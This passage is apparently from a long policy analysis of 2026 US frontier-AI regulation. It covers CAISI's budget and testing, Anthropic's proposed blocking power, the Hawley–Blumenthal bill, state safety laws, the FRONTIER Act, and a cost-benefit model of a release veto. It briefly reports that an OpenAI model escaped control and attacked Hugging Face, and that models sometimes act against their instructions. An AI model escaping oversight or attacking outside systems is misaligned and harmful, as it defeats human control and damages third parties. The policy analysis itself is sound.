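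IFP's lower estimate supports this reading. For $26 million a year, close to the 2027 request, IFP thinks CAISI could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards. Raising the budget to $84 million would pay for more frequent and comprehensive testing, close work with the intelligence agencies, a centre for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks, and large teams in international standards bodies. If Congress cared only about pre-release evaluation, it could leave out some of this.

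### Experts, methods and access

Khan does not think computing power limits the agency much, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. Published prices support this. Each attempt at The Last Ones may use up to 100 million tokens, so at GPT-5.4 mini's price of $4.50 per million output tokens, ten attempts cost at most $4,500. For a model ten times as expensive, they would cost at most $45,000, about an eighth of the yearly cost of one specialist. For the cost of one more employee, CAISI could run dozens more attempts and replace its imprecise one-in-ten result with a reasonably precise one.

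The agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings, but CAISI still needs suitable machines, staff with clearances, and a way for other agencies to pass secret information to an office in the Commerce Department. Khan warns that sharing such intelligence with the testers may be harder than gathering it. Money can pay for the machines, but the rest requires cooperation among agencies that, in 2026, had not agreed on who should lead.

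The supply of specialists is the tighter limit. At $100 million, CAISI's staff of 190 to 200 specialists would equal a large share of the few hundred that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the whole field, so the agency would probably have to train newcomers. It would also compete for experienced people with developers that pay far more than the government. The fast hiring powers OpenAI recommends would speed up hiring, but Khan observes that they do not close the pay gap. IFP says that NIST can use special authorities to pay senior researchers above the usual federal maximum, so a larger budget would help somewhat.

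Britain's experience gives some reason for optimism, since it shows that a government can evidently put about $80 million to use on AI testing. Its institute has built up a budget of that size in a country with fewer frontier developers to recruit from, and CAISI relied on it as a partner in the Kimi K3 tests. But building up the British institute took several years of steady support, and CAISI has had three heads since April 2026 and an uncertain place in the government. Some people argue that CAISI's new closeness to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reported. Others fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, a prospect that would be unlikely to attract independent-minded scientists.

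Immature test methods also limit what new staff could do at first. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guide open for comment until March 2026, says "consistent practices" for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Britain and the United States also use different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to that, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The companies have an interest in facing one set of tests instead of two, but the complaint is fair, because a developer has an easy excuse to ignore the harsher verdict if two competent institutes could reach different ones on the same model.

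Funding can speed up this research, and the largest item in IFP's plan is $24.6 million for building evaluations and standards. IFP expects that CAISI could build most of its tests early, use them for many years before they needed major changes, and then move the staff to other work. CAISI's results make that look optimistic. By July 2026 the best American models were averaging 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 had answered every question on one of the mathematics tests. Once the leading models pass a test, CAISI can no longer use it to tell which is more dangerous or how fast they are improving, so it would have to keep paying people to write harder tests.

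A larger staff can make better use of a short period of access because several teams can test different abilities at the same time. But an uplift study has to give its volunteers time to attempt the task, so a team that receives a model two weeks before launch will not finish one, however many people it has. These studies need earlier access, which Congress could require but a larger budget would not provide.

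Besides granting access, developers decide which version of a model CAISI receives and whether its safeguards are off, and their engineers know best how to get top performance from a model they have just built. The agency can check some of this, as it did when it reproduced DeepSeek's published score, but an unreleased model has no published scores. With more staff, CAISI could notice a weak version or a poor connection sooner. It would still have to ask the company to fix the problem, and under the present agreements the company could refuse.

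## How a pre-release approval rule would work, and the case for and against it

Under its 2026 agreements CAISI could ask a developer to fix a problem, but it could not hold back a launch. An approval rule would give a public body that power. OpenAI openly backed licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. By June 2026 the best-known case for a power to block launches came from OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic (2026), which published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. The framework came with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Senate also had a shorter 2025 bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Neither proposal works like a licence application.

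### When Anthropic would let the government block a model

Amodei wants Congress to treat frontier AI much as it treats aviation. He writes that models should go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards. Anthropic is more tentative in its framework. It recommends a set of duties for developers, but lists only "possible approaches" to blocking unsafe models and says there is much room for debate about them.

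The duties would apply to developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The training threshold alone would exclude few serious competitors, because 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million on a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

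Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a summary of the results with each major release, and a report on the overall risk from their models at least every six months. They would also have to use an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the company's most capable models, and publish its own view of the risk. A government agency could eventually do this work. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to keep companies from choosing a lenient one.

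The agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under one option, it would have to sue to get any of these, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe was imminent.

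Under this scheme, a developer can release a model without applying for permission or waiting for the evaluator to finish. Suppose a company releases a model in March and reports that the biological risk is low. In July, the evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report and disagrees. The agency can go to court, stop the company's next model and perhaps restrict the current one, but the public has already had the March model for four months. The scheme is better at reversing releases than preventing them, and Amodei's comparison with aircraft makes it sound stricter than it is.

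### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would cover anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, but it sets no minimum for revenue or spending. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start a programme of classified tests, including attacks by expert red teams. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

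Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, and the ban also covers publishing an open model's weights. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated fully could release the model however serious those risks were. On that point, the bill is closer to OpenAI's blueprint than to licensing.

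Unlike the blueprint, the bill sets no deadline for evaluations. A developer that has not yet answered a request for information is out of compliance and may not release its model, so an official could delay the release by continuing to ask for more. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post by a specialist in security rules for chemical plants, argues that the duty to supply information and the penalty behind it amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The bill encourages that growth by requiring the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The programme would also develop options up to "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

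If Congress later required models to pass a test before release, it would need better definitions than the bill contains. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Every current model sometimes does this, so none could pass a test based on that definition. The bill also provides no new money, although it would have the department build a testing programme in three months.

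### What Congress had done by December 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, showed no later action as of June 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

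Anthropic's idea of a blocking power checked by courts got further, reaching talks in the Senate. Rozen reported on September 11 that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). Disagreement over who should run the tests held up the talks, according to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stopped by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

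*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in the first week of December that included a power to block models: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one it describes as full licensing. That bill would require approval before a release, which Altman had urged Congress not to do six months earlier. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block a model. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, though the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

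### How aircraft and drugs get approval

Advocates and opponents of approval both draw comparisons with older industries, and aviation is one of their two main examples. An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a new design. The company and the agency agree on how to show that the design meets published standards. The company then carries out the tests and gets the certificate once the FAA accepts the results. The FAA lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. It can also ground an aircraft it has approved, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. That history supports Amodei's call for a power to reverse releases as well as block them. It also shows the danger of relying on checkers paid by the company, which would apply to Anthropic's private evaluators too unless the government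 found another way to fund them.

A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for human trials. It may start the trials 30 days later unless the agency orders a hold. After several rounds of trials, it must convince the FDA that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. Amodei says this process typically takes seven to eight years. He fears that AI will produce more good drug candidates than the system can handle. In one essay, he asks for both an approval power over AI and quicker approvals for the medicines AI helps to invent. He argues that AI itself brings new dangers that emerge fast, while drug regulators assume that most candidates will fail and may soon be too pessimistic.

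The 30-day rule for trials prevents a slow reviewer from holding up a trial by default, but still lets a reviewer with concerns stop it. The argument over AI usually treats these two features as alternatives. Congress could combine them by letting a developer release a model once the evaluation deadline had passed, unless CAISI had by then found a specified danger. OpenAI would still be protected from delays at an overworked agency, and would lose only the freedom to release a model after such a finding.

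Drug and aircraft makers also carry the burden of proof, whereas the agency Anthropic proposes would have to show that a developer had committed a violation. Who carries that burden decides the outcome when tests are inconclusive, as they often will be with AI. A model that nobody could prove safe would stay off the market under the rule Kevin Hassett described in May, but would stay on it under Anthropic's.

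The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its dangers, but neither Anthropic's framework nor the Senate bill provides for doing the same with an AI model. That matters most in hacking, because the people who repair software can use a model to find the same flaws that attackers would use it to find.

### Objections to a veto, and the replies

Amodei himself used to make one of the main arguments against early regulation, that nobody knew what to test. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, laws written in advance could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that with a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95% of the compliance effort could well go to the ones that hardly matter. He now believes the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and his main evidence is what Mythos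 could do to computer systems. That evidence answers the earlier argument well for hacking, the easiest of these dangers to test, but less well for biology and loss of control, which he says may follow soon.

Anthropic's design avoids some of the problem, because a court can decide whether a company published its report, or gave the evaluator enough access, without relying on test scores. Only the fourth violation depends on a judgement about danger, and Anthropic does not say how large a risk must be to count as "significant".

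Politicians most often object that an approval rule would cause delay, usually with China in mind. David Sacks raised this objection with Trump in May. In September, Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, Solender reported. How strong the objection is depends on how the rule is designed. Anthropic's scheme has no waiting period, while under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill officials could hold a model for as long as they kept asking questions. Testing and auditing also take time and money, even when no agency can block a release. The House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan gave no agency a veto, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out, but critics in the industry still attacked its "aggressive auditing regime", according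 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Adam Thierer worries that officials would abuse the power. A government that can hold up a company's most valuable product can ask for favours, including changes to the model's answers about politics. To guard against this, Anthropic's options would let the agency act only on the listed violations, require it to hold models of equal ability to the same standard, and subject it to quick review by a judge.

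Supporters of a statute also argue that officials already have the power to block releases and use it without such limits. The Institute for Law & AI calls the June export-control directive to Anthropic "a de facto licensing regime" and concludes that Congress urgently needs to write a proper framework. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes a similar argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which launched broadly only after the administration gave it the "green light". These cases are strong evidence that rejecting an approval law would not keep the government out of release decisions. But a new law would limit the existing powers only if Congress wrote it to do so. Anthropic's framework would not repeal the export-control authority, so a company could face both export controls and an approval rule.

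Khan's comparison of OpenAI's requirements to a tollbooth for startups fits an approval rule even better, because a startup with one product and a year of cash may not survive the wait for a decision, while an established company can. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, addressed this kind of worry in a statement on the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases, saying that tying coverage to heavy research spending would limit the law to a handful of companies and spare startups. Anthropic's thresholds do the same. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's do not, since 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million at the chip price used above, and a well-funded startup can raise that much. But as training gets cheaper, spending thresholds can miss dangerous models. A company that spent $900 million a year, earned little and built a model able to help with a biological attack would escape Anthropic's rules.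 Anthropic expects to need a threshold based on abilities eventually, but suggests it as a replacement for the computing threshold and does not mention dropping the financial one.

Foreign open models are harder to regulate. The Senate bill's ban on releasing untested models would formally apply to a Chinese developer, but the Energy Department would probably be unable to collect a fine in China or recall a file that people had already copied. A veto might not gain much time either, since an open model might match a blocked American one after about four months, based on the lag CAISI found in GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

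A four-month delay is useful if defenders use the blocked model to find and patch the software flaws it can exploit. It is much less useful against a pathogen, where the defences Anthropic lists include disease surveillance, stockpiles of protective equipment and stronger public health systems. Anthropic says the most important investments of this kind take years. It therefore treats a veto as half of a policy and also asks governments to prepare for attacks that use models from anywhere.

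### Why some people want a power to stop a release

Amodei's case for a veto rests mainly on irreversible harms. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad tax advice and compensate its customers, but a pathogen released with a model's help copies itself, spreads and can evolve around countermeasures. Amodei also thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, more so than in hacking. He accepts that the rules may have to become tougher than those for aircraft if AI comes to resemble nuclear material, but he does not want to write the tougher rules yet.

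A model blocked from release can still be dangerous, because thieves can steal it and the company's own staff can keep using it. Anthropic would therefore require companies to keep model weights under strong security and to report on risky models they use internally, which a rule limited to public releases would miss. A July 2026 House bill would instead authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

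Khan objects that lawsuits come too late in the worst cases. The reply is that a company that expects to pay for a disaster will take care beforehand, which is true for many harms. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for a $100 billion accident and has a strong reason to avoid one. But it could not pay for a $10 trillion pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Victims would also have to prove that the model, and not a textbook or another company's model, enabled the harm.

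Publicity also has limits. Anthropic spent 2025 supporting laws that made developers disclose their tests, and Amodei now says it is time to go further. A published warning helps if customers or investors punish the company for ignoring it. They may do so when a product harms its users, but are less likely to when it works well for them and endangers other people.

The remaining argument for an approval rule is commercial pressure. A company that delays a model on its own loses customers to rivals that don't, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in their September letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," citing groups of AI agents that had broken into public websites and systems. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Under this pressure, they may well do so if the rule binds their competitors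 on the same day. Their support also warrants some suspicion, since a rule that all the leaders can afford will burden them less than a company trying to catch up.

Developers sometimes hold back a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. But by June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Better safeguards may have justified the release, but the decision was Anthropic's to make. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about how often a developer would release a model despite a bad test result, and neither company offers an estimate.

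### What a veto adds to testing

A simple calculation shows why that estimate matters. Mandatory testing without a veto already prevents harm whenever a developer heeds a bad result. A veto changes the outcome only when the developer would have released the model anyway. It then does good if the model was dangerous and harm if the testers were wrong. The average gain for each model tested is

Net gain = p·s·r·H − (1 − p)·f·q·D

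- *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous.
- *s* is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch.
- *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of safe models that fail.
- *r* and *q* are the chances that a developer would release a dangerous or a safe model despite a bad result.
- *H* is the harm avoided by blocking a dangerous model, and *D* the loss from blocking a safe one.

This example uses invented values of p = 0.02, s = 0.6, r = 0.3, H = $100 billion, q = 0.8 and D = $2 billion. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous. The tests catch 12, and developers would have released 3.6 of those, so the veto avoids $360 billion of harm. If f = 0.1, the tests also fail 98 of the 980 safe models. Developers would have released about 78 of those, so blocking them loses about $157 billion. The veto's net benefit is about $0.2 billion per model. If f = 0.3, the losses from blocking safe models triple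 to about $470 billion, and the veto produces a net loss of about $0.1 billion per model.

| Change to the example | Net gain per model at f = 0.1 | Net gain per model at f = 0.3 | False alarm rate at which the veto stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20bn | −$0.11bn | 23% |
| Tests catch 90% of dangerous models | $0.38bn | $0.07bn | 34% |
| Developers would release only 10% of dangerous models that fail | −$0.04bn | −$0.35bn | 8% |
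| Only 1 model in 200 is dangerous | −$0.07bn | −$0.39bn | 6% |
| Blocking a safe model costs $0.5bn | $0.32bn | $0.24bn | 92% |
| A dangerous model does $1 trillion of harm | $3.44bn | $3.13bn | Never |

The third row fits someone who trusts developers to act on bad results, an assumption OpenAI's blueprint makes. The last row fits someone worried about a pandemic, and there the quality of the tests hardly affects the answer. Between those positions, test quality matters a good deal, and the money Altman asked for would pay to improve it.

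Suppose a law fails any model that completes a simulated network attack in more than 20% of its attempts. Suppose also that a dangerous model's true success rate is 30% and a safe model's is 10%. With ten attempts, the number CAISI and its British partner gave Kimi K3, the dangerous model would pass by chance 38% of the time and the safe one would fail 7% of the time. With 100 attempts, those error rates would fall to about 2% and less than 0.1%. If all dangerous and safe models were like these two, the extra attempts would raise the veto's gain from about $0.26 billion to $0.59 billion per model. At the higher price in the earlier cost example, the 90 extra attempts would add at most about $400,000. More attempts would not fix a badly designed test, though, and designing a better one takes longer and costs more.

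Altman's two requests therefore conflict to some extent. Better tests from CAISI would weaken the complaint that a veto would be arbitrary. OpenAI could answer that developers would also take better tests more seriously, which would lower *r* and make a veto less useful.

The formula treats every dangerous model alike. In practice, the most obviously dangerous models are the ones testers catch, and developers would hold those back without an order, so the veto probably gains less than the product of the averages suggests. An average of $100 billion can also come from a 1% chance of $10 trillion, which many people would pay more than the average to avoid. Foreign open models reduce *H*, because blocking one company's model may only postpone the harm.

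False alarms may not be random either. An official could reject safe models from a company they dislike and approve dangerous ones from a friend's company, and no single value of *f* describes this bias.

The calculation also assumes that a veto leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged. Developers might build safer models because they feared a refusal. They might also stop volunteering versions with the safeguards off if a tester's finding could block a launch, and *s* would then fall. In the example, the tests miss 8 of the 20 dangerous models, and customers might trust those 8 more if the government had approved them than if it had only published its findings.

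The formula also omits emergency powers. If Zvi Mowshowitz is right that a president would step in after a sufficiently alarming test, some of the releases counted under *r* would never happen, even without an approval law.

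## State AI safety laws and the bills before Congress

California and New York had enacted safety laws for frontier developers when Altman came to Washington, and Illinois was working on a third. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the rules these laws share, add testing by CAISI, and stop the states from regulating the same risks. House members from both parties wrote bills that would enact parts of this plan, but none had become law by early December 2026.

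### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Hawley and Blumenthal also chose. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model by the day of its release and tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

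Under California's SB 53, no state official tests a model or approves its release. A company could report that its new model had alarming abilities and release it the same day without breaking the law, as long as the report was truthful and the company had followed its own framework.

New York came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have applied that test to their own models, without needing state approval. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also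 creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Lehane wrote in July that California had established the disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois, with SB 315, had completed them by "requiring independent verification of key disclosures". By his description, SB 315 is a disclosure and audit law. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a July document from Lori Trahan's office, lists it among the state statutes on frontier safety.

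### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its plan for these laws reverse federalism. States try out a common set of rules first, and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. In the blueprint, OpenAI describes the three state laws as the foundation for a federal law and "not its endpoint", because Congress would add a formal role for CAISI and stronger federal testing. Finally, the federal law would override, or preempt, state laws on the same risks.

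Until Congress acts, Lehane wants more states to pass laws that mirror the existing ones, which would create a national standard in practice. He warned them against adding much else, arguing that extra provisions lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules that diverts developers' money from safety, especially at small companies. He also thinks states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems.

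Lehane has a point about the technical reviews, since few states could assemble a team able to test whether a frontier model would help with biological weapons. His case against extra provisions is weaker. OpenAI praises the states as laboratories, but Illinois improved on California's law by adding an audit requirement. If every state had followed Lehane's advice from the start, Congress would have had no such requirement to copy. After preemption, OpenAI would have states experiment only on other subjects, such as child safety, electricity and AI education.

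Timing is the main difficulty. Khan warns that Congress could preempt state law with a single clause, long before CAISI has the standards and test methods to do its part. That would remove state law before the federal system could work. California would lose the most, because SB 53 is already in force with its own definitions and penalties.

To prevent this, OpenAI's plan asks Congress to override the states only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". That phrase could mean either that Congress has passed the framework or that the framework is operating, which could be years later. Khan argues that companies would get the legal certainty OpenAI promises only if the federal system is operating when state laws stop applying.

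The danger is greater for some rules than for others. Khan considers disclosure the part Congress could set up fastest, since SB 53, the European Union's code of practice and the companies' own reports can serve as templates. Audits need auditors and common standards, and tests for recursive self-improvement need methods that do not exist. Congress could therefore end each state duty on the day the matching federal duty begins, starting with disclosure. Neither the blueprint nor the leading House bill does this.

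Khan also expects years of lawsuits over what counts as "the same frontier safety risks". If a state fined a company because its chatbot helped a teenager build a bomb, the company would call this a frontier safety matter for the federal government, and the state would call it ordinary consumer protection.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, the day Mike Johnson had named for the release of a House framework, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The 269-page text from Trahan's office, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a print date of June 2, the same date as the blueprint and the June order. Its first title deals with frontier AI. The draft covers developers' safety duties, cybersecurity, preemption, the workforce, free speech and international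 cooperation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies transparency, audits and preemption as the key provisions.

The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, much of the money Altman wanted. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said that it set one standard for how companies develop models while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children" (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

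A three-year limit on the ban partly addresses Khan's objection. If the federal system worked badly or never started, states could legislate again after three years, and Congress would have to show results before it renewed the ban. But states would still have no rules of their own during those years, when AI may change a great deal.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, the Washington Examiner reported, and Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption before its release. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

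Obernolte then advanced the main parts of the draft as separate bills. One would establish and fund CAISI, and another would set duties for developers and override state laws. Congress could therefore override state laws without creating the stronger CAISI that OpenAI had made part of its condition for preemption.

### The CAISI bill and its $20 million

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18 with one Democrat and three Republicans. The bill would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25.

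H.R. 9363 would authorise less money than the draft. Roll Call reported that it would provide $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation but less than the $28 million the administration had requested for 2027. On the earlier staffing estimate, $20 million would pay for about 44 people. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said the sponsors could not yet know the right amount but would have a better idea when the bill was ready for a full House vote. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the agency could hire.

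Nobody on the committee seems to have argued that $100 million was too much. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, a Texas Republican, said that funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". But he also wanted an authorisation that would not "undermine future progress on the bill", which suggests he feared a large figure would lose the bill votes later.

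According to the House Science Committee, its members gave CAISI three new tasks: developing standards for AI agents, researching how models reach their answers, and assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. The last task is close to the work on recursive self-improvement OpenAI had asked for. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the committee, withdrew her proposal to authorise money for repaying loans. The money could have helped CAISI repay its advance from the Technology Modernization Fund.

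Two other bills approved that day would support outside testing. One would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking flaws in AI systems. The other would pay for fellowships and training for people who build and evaluate trustworthy AI, and an amendment added support for independent testing. The second bill would ease the shortage of evaluators only slowly, but few other proposals address it. A separate bill from Rep. Lieu's office includes provisions on CAISI.

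The case for giving CAISI more money got stronger in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. At a House hearing that week, Obernolte said the incident showed the urgency of CAISI's mission, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI's funding had stayed at $10 million for three years.

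Congress would also have to appropriate any money it authorised. The House Appropriations Committee approved the 2027 spending bill for the Commerce Department by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, three weeks before Altman's visit (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). Scott Franklin said on June 4 that he was securing additional money for CAISI through the 2027 spending process, but he gave no amount. Efforts to fund the agency were therefore under way before Altman asked, so any increase could not simply be credited to his visit.

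### Who must do what under the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23. The bill sets duties for developers, which it sorts into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
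| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a yearly auditor; report the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

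Much of the bill comes from California's law, which is how reverse federalism is supposed to work. Both define a frontier model the same way and set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill is stricter in places. It allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and imposes fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

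A company that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would not need a framework, an audit or an assessor, because a company must also have revenue to reach the higher tiers. Such a company could do several kinds of dangerous work before it had a product. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but could not lower them to cover a cheaper, more efficient model that proved just as dangerous.

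A large developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records and report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its framework. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. OpenAI's blueprint had none of these protections. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not pass the audit by writing a weak one.

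The licensed assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would have a harder job because they would judge whether a very large developer's safety measures are good enough. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license them after finding that they were independent of the industry and had sound methods. The assessors would report at least every six months.

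They would find that a developer has done enough if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of each. Read literally, the bill would allow a company with a very valuable product to take more risk. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, but the first is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits and the second $500 million. The bill would accept the first model's safety measures and reject the second's, although the two are equally dangerous.

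If an assessor found a weakness, it would send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. By day 30, the developer would have to send the government its response and publish a redacted version of the report. The bill requires the developer to answer the recommendations and lets Commerce write rules on when the developer must take corrective action.

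Assessors would have reasons to be strict and reasons to be lenient. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. This would encourage assessors to warn of problems. But the developer would choose the assessor, and people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

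The FRONTIER Act does not require a government test before release, and it does not mention or fund CAISI. It would fit OpenAI's September endorsement of audits but leave out the testing requirement at the centre of the blueprint.

### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The June draft gave no agency a veto, but section 8 of the July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

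The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, with advance notice to the developer unless the danger left no time. The developer would have 10 days after the order took effect to request a hearing, where the government would have to show that its evidence was adequate. The secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Except for constitutional claims, the developer could not challenge the order in court until it was final, so a model could be off the market for 40 days before a judge considered whether the secretary was right.

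This differs from the approval rule Altman opposed in June because it lets a developer release a model unless an official has found a danger. A company preparing to sell shares could more easily accept a power the government should rarely use, although a single order could still ruin a launch.

Section 8 would also protect developers from improvised restrictions. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this section, and a developer could sue over an order issued any other way. Supporters of a statute had argued that Congress should set rules for the powers officials already use, and this clause is an attempt to do that. Its weakness is that it depends on the reason an official gives. If a restriction were based mainly on foreign access to a model, or on a smaller danger, the clause would not cover it and existing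 laws would still apply.

### How the FRONTIER Act would override state law

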